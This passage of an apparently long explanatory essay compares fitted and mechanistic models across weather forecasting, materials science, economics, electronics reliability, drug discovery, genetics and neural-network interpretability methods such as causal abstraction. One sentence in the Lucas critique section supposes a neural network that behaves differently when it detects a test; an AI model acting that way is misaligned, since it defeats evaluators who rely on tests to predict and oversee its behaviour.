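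The ranking also depends on what counts as the true temperature. ERA5 and the starting data for HRES are both estimates of past weather, and they differ on which heat records were broken. In 2022, ERA5 had about 623,000 heat records and the HRES data had about 796,000, but only about 317,000 appeared in both. The table uses the HRES data. The learned models lost much of their lead when measured against ERA5, and three days ahead they were worse than the raw ensemble at giving the probability of a record. They did better again when measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though their lead was smaller than in the table. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 reduced the error in the probability of a record by 10% and WeatherGen by 7%.

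These results make it hard to argue that learned models in general forecast record heat worse than physics-based ones. They do not refute Zhang and colleagues' evidence about the single-forecast models, and they cover only one variable in one year. It is still an open question whether learned ensembles can forecast record rain or wind. Wessel and colleagues also say that ECMWF has made its ensemble's grid finer since 2022.

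Google released a successor, WeatherNext 3, in September 2026. The research summary, *WeatherNext 3*, claims significantly better rainfall forecasts than earlier global models of both kinds, and much smaller temperature and humidity errors at stations left out of the training data. Google says rainfall forecasts improved by 60% over WeatherNext 2, according to RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026). These are the developer's own figures, and they do not settle the question about records.

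A model that forecasts next week's weather well may still respond incorrectly to a deliberate change. Gavin reports that learned models produced very different and mostly unreliable results when researchers raised all ocean temperatures by the same amount.

### From electrons to a steel rail

Materials scientists often use different models at different scales. Quantum calculations give the forces between atoms, atomic simulations use those forces to show how defects form and move, and continuum models use the resulting stiffness and strength to predict how a whole part bends or breaks. No single model could cover the full range, because even a cube of iron a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 85 billion atoms, and an atomic simulation typically advances by about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step.

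Learned interatomic potentials now shorten this chain. A researcher uses quantum mechanics to calculate the energies and forces for many small groups of atoms, then trains a model to predict them from the positions of each atom's neighbours. Doubling the number of atoms requires about eight times as much computation with a common quantum method but only twice as much with most learned potentials, so researchers can simulate far more atoms at close to quantum accuracy. They also no longer have to choose a simple formula for the forces by hand, but the potential can fail for arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data.

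Passing a few numbers from one model to the next works if the smaller scale affects the larger one only through those numbers. A growing crack doesn't meet this condition, because the stress in the surrounding metal determines which bonds break at the tip, and each broken bond changes the stress. A simulation may use quantum mechanics at the tip, an atomic model around it and a continuum model further out, all running at once and exchanging forces at their borders. *Beyond Reduction and Emergence*, a philosophical study of multiscale modelling, argues that the choice of technique should depend partly on how independent the scales are and how varied the material's intermediate structure is.

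A steel rail has important structure at scales between its atoms and the whole rail. The atoms form a regular lattice with many local faults, called dislocations, which move when something strikes the rail and absorb much of the energy. Franklin, following the philosopher Mark Wilson, explains that a model with a perfect lattice would make steel seem far more brittle than it is. Steel may also contain cementite, a hard compound of iron and carbon, in regions tens of micrometres across. Dislocations can't pass through cementite, so the rail can be brittle where many dislocations have collected against it.

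The standard formula for the stress needed to move a dislocation is (2μ/(1 − ν)) × exp(−2πd/(b(1 − ν))), where μ is the material's stiffness in shear, ν is Poisson's ratio, d is the distance between the sliding planes of atoms and b is the distance the atoms shift. With d equal to b and typical values for steel (μ = 80,000 megapascals and ν = 0.3), the result is about 29 megapascals. Sliding an entire plane of atoms at once would take roughly μ/2π, or 13,000 megapascals, so scaling up from a perfect lattice would overestimate the stress needed by a factor of more than 400. Reducing d/b from 1 to 0.7 makes the stress given by the formula 15 times higher, which helps explain why ceramics, with their low d/b, tend to crack instead of bending.

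### Does this count against reductionism?

The philosopher Robert Batterman uses cases like this to argue against reductionism. In passages from 2013 that Franklin quotes, Batterman accepts that a material's stiffness must reflect its atomic structure, but calls it naive to think the stiffness can be derived straightforwardly from atomic facts. A modeller who works upward usually assumes that the material is uniform at scales larger than the sample, then averages. This assumption is false for steel, and correcting the error requires information about the size, shape and arrangement of structures at intermediate scales. Batterman also rejects working only from the top down, and favours methods that use these intermediate structures to connect atomic and continuum models.

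Julia Bursten discusses a simulation of a tiny crack in a solid. She argues that quantum mechanics lacks the concepts to describe pressure waves or thermal fluctuations in the solid, though both affect how the crack grows.

Franklin agrees that scaling up from the lattice doesn't work as a method here. But he thinks reductionism still holds as a claim about the world, because facts about the atoms explain why a description in terms of dislocations works. A dislocation's width depends on the balance between one kind of energy that tends to narrow it and another that tends to widen it. Calculating this balance takes only a few facts about the lattice, so most of the atoms' individual movements make no difference. By the same reasoning, the description stops working if the lattice becomes so irregular that a dislocation no longer stands out, as happens when the metal melts.

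He does not claim to have shown that every such description can be explained this way. He thinks reductionism gains or loses support case by case. He also acknowledges that some constants in the dislocation model may come from measurements or from models at other scales. Batterman could reply that this is the outside information he meant.

Franklin's argument explains why dislocations are useful variables, but not where they are in a particular rail. Their positions depend on how the mill cooled and rolled the steel, and an engineer has to measure them or model the manufacturing. Batterman is therefore right that the laws governing atoms are not enough to predict the rail's strength. But the positions of the dislocations and the cementite are still facts about where the atoms are, so a reductionist of Franklin's kind can accept Batterman's point.

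## When does a fitted model fail, and does knowing the mechanism do better?

A fitted model takes its form or its constants from data on a system's overall behaviour, so it can fail when someone changes the system. The economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated this with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). A driver who tests a car on a flat, dry road can record its top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal and find a very accurate relation between the two. That relation may be enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can become inaccurate as soon as any part of the car changes.

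Suppose, as a rough model, that the engine's push is proportional to how far the driver presses the pedal, and that air resistance is proportional to the square of the speed. The car stops accelerating when the two forces are equal, so its top speed is proportional to the square root of the pedal position. If a quarter of the pedal's travel gives 100 km/h, a rule fitted to the tests will give the top speed as 200 km/h times the square root of the fraction pressed. The owner then fits a roof box that raises air resistance by 21%. With the pedal a quarter down, the car reaches 91 km/h, but the fitted rule still gives 100. Someone who knows the formulas for the two forces can increase the air resistance by 21% and get 91.

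Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it stays true when other things change, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. He considered all the structures that the system could plausibly have, such as the car with a roof box, a worn engine or soft tyres. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of them. The formula for air resistance still holds after a change of engine, and the formula for the engine's push still holds when a roof box is added. The fitted rule depends on both formulas, so it fails when either changes. According to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans used a more practical test, in which a relation is autonomous if a modeller can move it from one model to another.

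Past data may not reveal every factor a relation depends on. The car's shape never changed on the test road, so a modeller who looked only at the measurements would have no reason to include it. Haavelmo thought economists often dropped factors because a simple relation fitted the data as well as a complicated one, and were then surprised when one of those factors later changed. But a relation with little autonomy can still hold for decades if nothing it depends on changes.

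### Policies that change people's behaviour

By the early 1970s, economists were using large models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), applied Haavelmo's point about the car to these models. He argued that their predictions about new policies were worthless, however well the models forecast. People decide what to buy, make and invest partly by guessing what will happen next, and a new policy changes what they should expect. Their decisions then change, and so do the relations the economists had fitted.

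One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. In his model, sellers who see the price of their own goods rise can't tell at once whether customers want more of those goods or all prices are rising. They produce somewhat more in case demand for their goods has risen. Output therefore rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than people expected.

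Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and people have long expected inflation of 2%. In years with 4% inflation, output is 1% above its trend, and an economist who plots the data sees a stable trade-off between inflation and output. That relationship implies that permanent inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above trend. But once people expect 6%, none of the inflation is unexpected, and output returns to its trend.

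The slope of the curve can also change. In the model, it is proportional to r/(r + g), where r is the variance of prices between markets and g is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If g starts equal to r and then triples, the slope halves, because sellers now attribute most price rises to general inflation.

Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept adjusting the constants to correct recent errors, which works while the constants drift slowly. He noted that fitted Phillips curves had roughly predicted the start of the inflation then under way, but not the worsening of the trade-off that followed. A neural network that behaves differently when it detects a test would cause a similar problem for anyone who predicts its behaviour from tests.

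Many economists responded by building models from individuals' preferences and firms' technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), an economics blog post, accepts that Lucas had an important insight but argues that these newer models are open to the same objection. They replace a fitted relation with assumptions about individuals that may be just as untested. Lucas's own model can predict the effect of a new policy only if people know what the policy is, and he conceded that there would be many periods when they did not. To predict how firms would respond to a one-off tax credit, an economist would have to work out what rule the firms thought the government was following, which Lucas called difficult or perhaps impossible.

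A good match with overall data doesn't confirm the assumptions either, because very different behaviour can produce the same totals. Suppose each shopper divides £12 between bread and cheese at random. On average they spend £6 on bread, which buys six loaves at £1 each but only three at £2. Bread sales fall when the price rises, just as they would if every shopper carefully weighed the options. A model that assumes careful shoppers would fit these sales, but it could be badly wrong about the effects of a policy that works by informing people.

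### Predicting when electronics will fail

Reliability engineers have long had both a fitted and a mechanistic method for predicting how often electronics fail. The fitted method comes from a US military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, which defence contracts often required. The handbook gives each type of part a base failure rate and several factors that multiply it, all fitted to records of past failures. For one kind of transistor, the factors cover temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. Suppose the base rate is 0.01 failures per million hours and the factors are 2, 1, 0.5, 2 and 5, which gives a predicted rate of 0.1 failures per million hours. Engineers add up the rates of all the parts, so a board with 500 of these transistors has a predicted rate of 50 failures per million hours, or one every 20,000 hours on average.

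A handbook prediction is therefore built from the parts, but it doesn't include how a part fails. It also assumes a constant failure rate, under which a ten-year-old part is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one.

Engineers who use physics-of-failure models list the physical processes that can make a part fail, choose a formula for each, estimate the inputs and how much they vary, and calculate how the chance of failure changes over time. A solder joint, for example, can crack because the chip and the board expand by different amounts when they warm up. In a common simplified formula, the number of temperature swings a joint survives is inversely proportional to the square of the swing's size. If joints survive 1,000 swings of 100°C in a test chamber, they should survive 16,000 swings of 25°C, which is 44 years at one a day. Under a car's bonnet, with two swings of 70°C a day, they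 would last less than three years. The handbook can't show this difference directly, because it has a factor for steady temperature but no input for temperature swings.

*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) collects comparisons of handbook predictions with results from use or tests. It is an appendix to a US National Academies review of defence reliability, but it gives the view of three engineers who favour physics of failure, not a finding of the review panel. The table shows some of the comparisons, in average hours between failures.

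| Equipment | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft yaw damper | 4,600 | 55,993 |
| Office workstation | 7,800 | 92,000 |
| Aircraft audio selector | 12,400 | 6,706 |
| Army radio from supplier F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| Army radio from supplier E | 2,000 | 51 |

Of the 14 mostly commercial and aviation products that Peter and colleagues list, 12 lasted longer than predicted, by a factor of up to 12. Defence systems usually did worse than predicted, and in a 2013 survey of them, the predicted time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the time achieved. So engineers can't correct the handbook by assuming that it always errs in the same direction.

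The predictions are also not much use for choosing between designs. The army tested radios from nine suppliers in 1987, and the one with the best record, from supplier F, was predicted to be only fourth best. The predicted and observed rankings had a correlation of about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance among nine radios.

The handbook did worst when engineers applied it to new technology. They once used a formula meant for memory chips of about 4,000 bits on chips of 64,000 bits, and it predicted a failure every 13 seconds. The handbook was last revised in 1995, before many parts now in common use existed. Two surveys from the 1990s also attributed only 16% and 22% of failures in electronic systems to the parts, and the rest to causes such as design, manufacturing and software, which even perfect failure rates for parts would not have covered.

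Peter and colleagues show convincingly that the handbook predicts badly, but they include no matching table of physics-of-failure predictions. They argue that those models are scientifically superior, and admit that they have errors of their own and may be hard to combine when a system can fail in many ways. The models also need information that engineers often lack:

- the materials and dimensions of each part, and the defect rates of the factory that made it, which companies tend to keep secret
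- the temperatures, vibration and other loads that the product will meet in use
- how much the damage varies between apparently identical parts.

The handbook requires little more than a parts list and a rough description of the operating conditions, which helps explain why 80% of respondents to a 2008 survey still used it. Several related handbooks also remain in use, according to *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications*.

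### Finding drugs with and without a target

Drug researchers can begin with an effect or with a proposed mechanism. In phenotypic screening, they test many compounds on cells or animals and keep those that have the desired effect, such as killing a parasite, without assuming how they work. In target-based screening, they first choose a molecule, usually a protein, that they think drives the disease, and then look for compounds that act on it. The leukaemia drug imatinib came from target-based work. By 1985, researchers had found that a chromosome fault in patients' white blood cells produces an abnormal enzyme, and chemists later developed a compound to block it. Gene cloning made many more proteins available as targets around that time, and many companies quickly switched to the target-based approach.

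Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How Were New Medicines Discovered?*, checked whether the switch had helped. They traced the origins of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1999 to 2008, focusing on first-in-class drugs, which work in a way that no earlier drug did. Of the first-in-class drugs that were conventional small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic screening and only 17 from target-based screening, although the industry had concentrated on targets. In 2014, three researchers at the drug company Novartis extended the period to 2013 and came to the opposite conclusion.

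| | Swinney and Anthony | Novartis researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Drugs found without a target | 28, all called phenotypic | 33, of which 8 called phenotypic |
| Biologics (antibodies and other proteins) | 25, counted separately | 33, counted as target-based |
| Other | 5 | 2 |

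Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies sorted the drugs. The Novartis researchers counted biologics as target-based because developers normally design them to act on a known molecule. If Swinney and Anthony had done the same, target-based drugs would have led by 42 to 28 in their data.

The two teams also meant different things by phenotypic screening. Swinney and Anthony counted any discovery made without a target, while the Novartis researchers counted only discoveries that came from testing many compounds, mostly chosen at random. The Novartis team put 25 of its 33 drugs discovered without a target in a separate group, because each had started from a compound with known effects. One was varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. Its developers started from a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine.

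The two counts differ even on which drugs were first in class. Five of the 28 phenotypic drugs in the earlier count, including the antibiotic linezolid, do not appear in the later one at all.

Development time may explain some of the remaining difference. The Novartis researchers found that a target-based drug typically took 20 years from the first published idea to approval, so projects from the 1990s were only beginning to show results. Nearly all the drugs found without a target originated before 1985, when companies had few alternatives. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a delay but saw little sign of it in their ten years of data. Swinney later extended his count to 2017 in a lecture for HSTalks, but the public outline doesn't include the numbers.

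Neither count shows which approach works better, because both leave out failed projects. If companies ran ten target-based projects for every phenotypic one, a lead of 45 to 33 would mean that target-based projects succeeded much less often. Both teams also had to classify complicated histories by hand, and the Novartis researchers worked for a company with a stake in the question.

Swinney and Anthony also counted 164 later drugs that work in the same way as an earlier one. Target-based screening produced 83 of these and phenotypic screening produced 30. Once one drug has shown that acting on a certain protein helps patients, looking for others that act on it is much less risky. For a first-in-class drug, researchers still have to guess at that link, which may be easier in some diseases than in others. Among small molecules, target-based screening led by 5 to 3 in cancer, where researchers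 had identified some of the faulty proteins, but phenotypic screening led by 7 to 1 in disorders of the brain and nervous system.

Swinney and Anthony found that a drug rarely produced a useful effect just by binding to the right target. The outcome also depended on factors such as how long the drug stayed attached and how it changed the protein's shape.

### Showing a cause without its mechanism

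When Swinney and Anthony listed the 28 phenotypic drugs, the mechanisms of nine were unknown. Regulators could still approve those nine because clinical trials randomly assign patients to a drug or a comparison treatment, so a large enough difference in outcome is evidence that the drug caused it.

Geneticists also established causes long before they knew the mechanisms. Identical twins share all their genes, while other twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the heights of identical twins have a correlation of 0.9 and those of other twins 0.5. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.8, meaning that genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in height. This calculation doesn't require knowing which genes affect height. The assumption about upbringing could be wrong, but researchers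 can check it without identifying those genes, for example by studying twins who grew up apart.

A mechanism is itself a set of causal claims, so the people who still want to see one before they accept a causal claim could ask for the mechanism of each claim in the set. For example, showing that a gene affects height through a growth hormone requires showing that the gene affects the hormone and that the hormone affects height. Tracing every path and adding them up is also impractical for a trait like height, which thousands of genes affect slightly.

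Predicting a total effect from one known mechanism can give the wrong answer. Exercise burns energy but also makes people hungrier, so the energy burned isn't enough to predict how much weight someone will lose. Similarly, biologists sometimes disable a gene that performs an important step and see almost no change, because another gene takes over.

Breeders use heritability to predict the results of a deliberate change. If the heritability of milk yield is 0.3 and a farmer breeds only from cattle whose genes and conditions together put them 1,000 litres above average, their daughters should yield about 300 litres more than average. The farmer can predict this without knowing anything about the genes because only the choice of breeding animals changes. Heritability is much less reliable for predicting the effects of a change in environment. In many countries average height rose by about 10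 cm in roughly a century, mainly through better food and health, and nobody could have predicted that from height's heritability of 0.8.

### What makes a mechanism worth knowing

Knowing the mechanism helps most when someone plans a change that past data do not cover, such as adding a roof box to a car, adopting a new inflation policy or building a chip with 16 times as much memory. If conditions will stay much the same, a fitted model usually takes fewer resources and can be more accurate. Learned weather models are often more accurate on average, but the evidence is mixed for record-breaking weather.

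But people also have to know the mechanism completely enough to compute with it. Two formulas were enough for the car. For the solder joint, the formula's exponent comes from tests. If it were 2.5 instead of 2, the predicted life with daily temperature swings of 25°C would be 88 years instead of 44. A drug designer who knows the target but little about the rest of the disease can't calculate whether patients will recover.

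When the calculation isn't feasible, people can make the change on a small scale and measure the result, as in a clinical trial. This is much harder for a government considering permanent inflation of 6%, which is why economists still argue over models of individual behaviour despite the models' untested assumptions. Someone who knows only part of a mechanism can also tell when a fitted model needs new data. For example, a driver who knows only that air slows a car down has reason to repeat the speed tests after adding a roof box.

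## How can a higher-level description be tested against the parts beneath it?

A higher-level description can predict a system's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about how the system works. Suppose one network adds a and b and then adds c, while another adds b and c and then adds a. Both give the same sum for every input, such as 6 for 1, 2 and 3, so a researcher can't distinguish them by their outputs alone. The researcher has to change a value inside each network and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. Causal abstraction is a formal account of how the effects of such changes must match the description's predictions.

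### Two routes to the same result

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define abstraction for models made of variables and equations. An intervention sets some of the variables to chosen values and leaves the equations for the others alone. The definition also needs a map that turns each detailed state into a higher-level state. A researcher can then get from a detailed intervention to a higher-level result by two routes:

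- Make the change in the detailed model, work out what happens, and map the resulting state to the higher level.
- Find the higher-level change that matches the detailed one, make it in the higher-level model, and work out what happens there.

A researcher can intervene on the detailed model and translate the outcome into higher-level terms, then make the corresponding intervention directly on the higher-level model. The higher-level model is an abstraction of the detailed model if the two results match for every intervention the researcher allows, whatever the outside conditions.

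One example is a vote by 99 people. The detailed model has a variable for each person's vote and for each of two advertisements. The higher-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33, each made up of people who respond to advertising in the same way. Suppose the groups cast 12, 16 and 20 votes for a proposal, which loses with 48. An advertisement then wins over five people in the first group. Using the detailed model, the researcher works out all 99 votes and counts 53 in favour. In the higher-level model, the first group's total rises from 12 to 17, which also gives 53.

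Some interventions on the parts have no equivalent in the higher-level description. Forcing one person in a group of 33 to vote in favour doesn't set any higher-level variable, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 votes. Forcing all 33 to vote in favour sets the total.

The map between states has to determine which interventions match. An earlier definition let the modeller choose the matches separately, and Beckers and Halpern show that two models could then count as abstractions of each other even if one variable controlled another in the first model and had no effect on it in the second. They also require every higher-level state to correspond to at least one detailed state. In their strictest version, each detailed variable contributes to at most one higher-level variable, just as each voter belongs to one group.

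A causal abstraction is valid over a range of interventions, so whether a description passes depends on which interventions the researcher allows. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object described at the lower level by its mass, speed and height, and at the higher level by its kinetic and potential energy. An object of 2 kg moving at 3 m/s at a height of 10 m has 9 joules of kinetic energy and 196 joules of potential energy. Doubling only its mass doubles both energies. But a mass of 4 kg is compatible with any pair of energies, because speed and height can vary, so under the definition this intervention counts as no change at the higher level, and the higher-level model still gives 9 and 196. The description works if the researcher allows only interventions that set mass, speed and height together.

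### Copying a value from one run into another

For a neural network, the detailed state is the activations, and the higher-level model is the algorithm the researcher thinks the network uses. Suppose a small network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c, and the researcher thinks it first calculates a + b. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, a + b is 3 and the output is 6. With inputs 4, 5 and 6, a + b is 9 and the output is 15.

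In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on both sets of inputs, copies the activations thought to hold a + b from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3, and the output changes from 6 to 12. Copying the activations is the detailed change that corresponds to setting a + b to 9 in the higher-level algorithm.

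An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Each input in the second run is 3 higher than in the first, so copying a part that holds b + c or a + c would also give 12. Changing the second run's inputs to 4, 6 and 10 would separate these possibilities.

| What the copied part holds | Output after copying from 4, 5, 6 | Output after copying from 4, 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
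| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and measure the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Choosing which activations to copy is often hard, because a network may spread one value over many units that also carry other values. In distributed alignment search, researchers translate the activations into a new set of numbers, swap some of those numbers between runs, and translate back. They train the translation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm would give.

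### When the translation does the work

A translation trained to pass the test may calculate a value that the network never calculates. Suppose the network for adding three numbers really starts with b + c. One of its layers holds a, b + c and a leftover copy of c, and the network adds only the first two to get its output. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, the layer holds 1, 5 and 3. With inputs 4, 6 and 10, it holds 4, 16 and 10.

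A translation can calculate a + b by adding the layer's first two numbers and subtracting the third, which gives 3 in the first run and 10 in the second. The researcher replaces the 3 with the 10, leaves a at 1 and c at 3, and translates back, which sets the layer to 1, 12 and 3. The network then adds 1 and 12 to get 13, as the false hypothesis predicts. The same method works for every pair of inputs.

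Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the translation can be any reversible function, they can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to almost any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
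- some setting of each layer produces each possible output
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The leftover copy of c shows why the second assumption matters. If the layer held only a and b + c, inputs with different values of a + b could produce the same activations, so no translation could recover a + b.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations on language models. In their task, a sentence introduces two people and says one gave something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million or more learned the task. With a flexible translation, an algorithm for the task matched untrained models of every size perfectly. An untrained model has random weights and can't do the task by any algorithm, so the perfect match must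 come from the translation. This result goes further than the proof, which covers only networks that perform the task.

Limiting the translation to simple functions helps. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear functions, which multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add them up, the accuracy for the largest model rose roughly as the model learned the task. But this limit assumes that networks store values linearly, and there is strong evidence that they don't always. Even a linear translation can mislead, like the one that found a + b in the example above.

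A stricter limit allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances between activations. In the example, copying a + b would then give 10.7 instead of 13, and the false hypothesis would fail. But if the layer stored the leftover value as ten times c, the result would be 12.97, which a researcher would probably accept as 13.

Researchers can also test a translation on inputs unlike those used to train it. When the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, the flexible translation had low accuracy, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. This check takes little effort, but it would not catch the false hypothesis about a + b, which passes for all inputs. A researcher might still reject that hypothesis after noticing that the leftover copy of c never affects the network's output. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide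 how complex a translation may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can pass even without a flexible translation. For example, engineers can build an XOR gate, like those in the adder, in more than one way. One design checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and gives 1 if either check succeeds. The two designs always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ.

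Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough that they could search all its subnetworks. They looked for explanations in two ways.

Starting from two candidate algorithms, researchers searched a network that computes XOR for groups of units that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 arrangements that passed every interchange test, including at least one for each algorithm. They also started from the network itself, removing units and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each subnetwork as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

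Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from the network. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

An XOR gate has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has vastly more, and testing on them might rule out most of the competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers. But those layers were about as small as the XOR network, so the result is weak evidence about large models. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear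 in larger networks should show why.

Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need to know which explanation is right, because any explanation that lets them do this reliably is enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it serves their purpose.

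This is a good reason to accept descriptions at several levels, but it only partly answers Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations at the same level and for the same purpose. The two designs for XOR attribute different intermediate calculations to the network, which could matter to someone planning a change that none of the tests included.

One proposed remedy is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they think one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. They would rather require an explanation to cover the whole network and show that any parts it leaves out make no difference. This would take much more work, and they are unsure whether researchers can ever guarantee a single explanation.

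*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes that an explanation's intermediate steps should match the network's activations layer by layer. This rules out an explanation that only gets the outputs right. But a researcher again needs a map to compare the steps with the activations, and a flexible enough map can make the wrong steps fit. And the 159 arrangements in the XOR network had already passed tests of their intermediate values.

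### Lazebnik's radio

Researchers can check their methods on a system whose workings they already know. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik popularized the idea in 2002 with an essay asking whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the argument. In it, an engineer traces the components and draws a circuit diagram, which is enough to understand the radio and build another. A biologist instead gets a hundred radios, cuts one transistor out of each, and records what happens. If the radio buzzes, the biologist concludes that the missing transistor is necessary for normal sound.

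That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't explain what the transistor does and wouldn't help much in repairing a radio with a different fault. Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could fix a broken radio.

### Studying a processor as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a similar exercise on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level from transistors to instructions. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games for long, so they studied the processor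 while each game started up.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment in which transistors were removed one at a time to see whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves up to 385 transistors whose removal stopped one or two of the games. Some were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about processors might think they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

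No transistor is specific to one game. The transistors make up general-purpose circuits such as adders, which different games use differently. Suppose one game adds 4 and 3 as it starts, while another adds 127 and 1. If someone removes a transistor so that the fourth column of the binary adder can't pass on a carry, the first game still works because its sum has no carries, but the second game fails. The transistor seems to belong to the second game, but its function is to carry, and any other game that needed a carry there would fail too.

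Jonas and Kording also tried several methods that neuroscientists use to analyse recordings and wiring diagrams.

| Method | What it found | Why it didn't explain the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors with a strong relationship | The five shown had no direct role in setting the brightness |
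| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms similar to those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed others, such as one between two kinds of storage unit |
| Summarising all the activity in six signals | Signals that followed the clock and the switching between reading and writing memory | They revealed little about how the processor handles information |

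Some of these results were correct. The processor has a clock, and some of the influences between regions were real. But none of the methods led to the account that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains than on a processor. They agree that neurons are noisier than transistors and have far more inputs, and that evolution works differently from a design team. But in many ways the processor should be easier to study, since it has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can reach every part of it.

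Jonas and Kording also accept the objection that the games were a poor choice of experiment because each uses many functions of the processor at once. Removing transistors might have revealed more if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists have the same problem, because a task that uses only one function of a brain is very hard to find.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording searched a simulated processor's data for patterns without starting from a specific hypothesis about how it works. They suggest that someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to a region of the chip might be able to find an adder. A researcher could test for one with an interchange intervention, copying the voltages thought to represent one sum into a run with a different sum and checking whether the processor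 then stored the copied result. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against searching data for patterns than against testing a proposed algorithm, though a researcher still has to think of the right algorithm to test.

### What removing a part can show

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose rules for what researchers may conclude from different kinds of evidence. They treat these as separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

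- The network's activations contain some information.
- The network uses that information.
- A certain part performs a certain operation on it.
- The parts depend on one another in a certain way.
- The same account holds in other conditions or other networks.

They also advise checking how much each result depends on the measurement method, and treating the choice of level as a hypothesis. For example, a researcher who finds a meaningful unit should check whether the information is also spread across other units.

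Removing a transistor shows that the processor needs it, but not what operation it performs. Even the evidence that a part is needed can mislead. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from the silenced one. Removing part of a neural network can instead make that part look less important than it is, because later parts may partly compensate for its absence.

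Several interventions together can reveal more than any one of them. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

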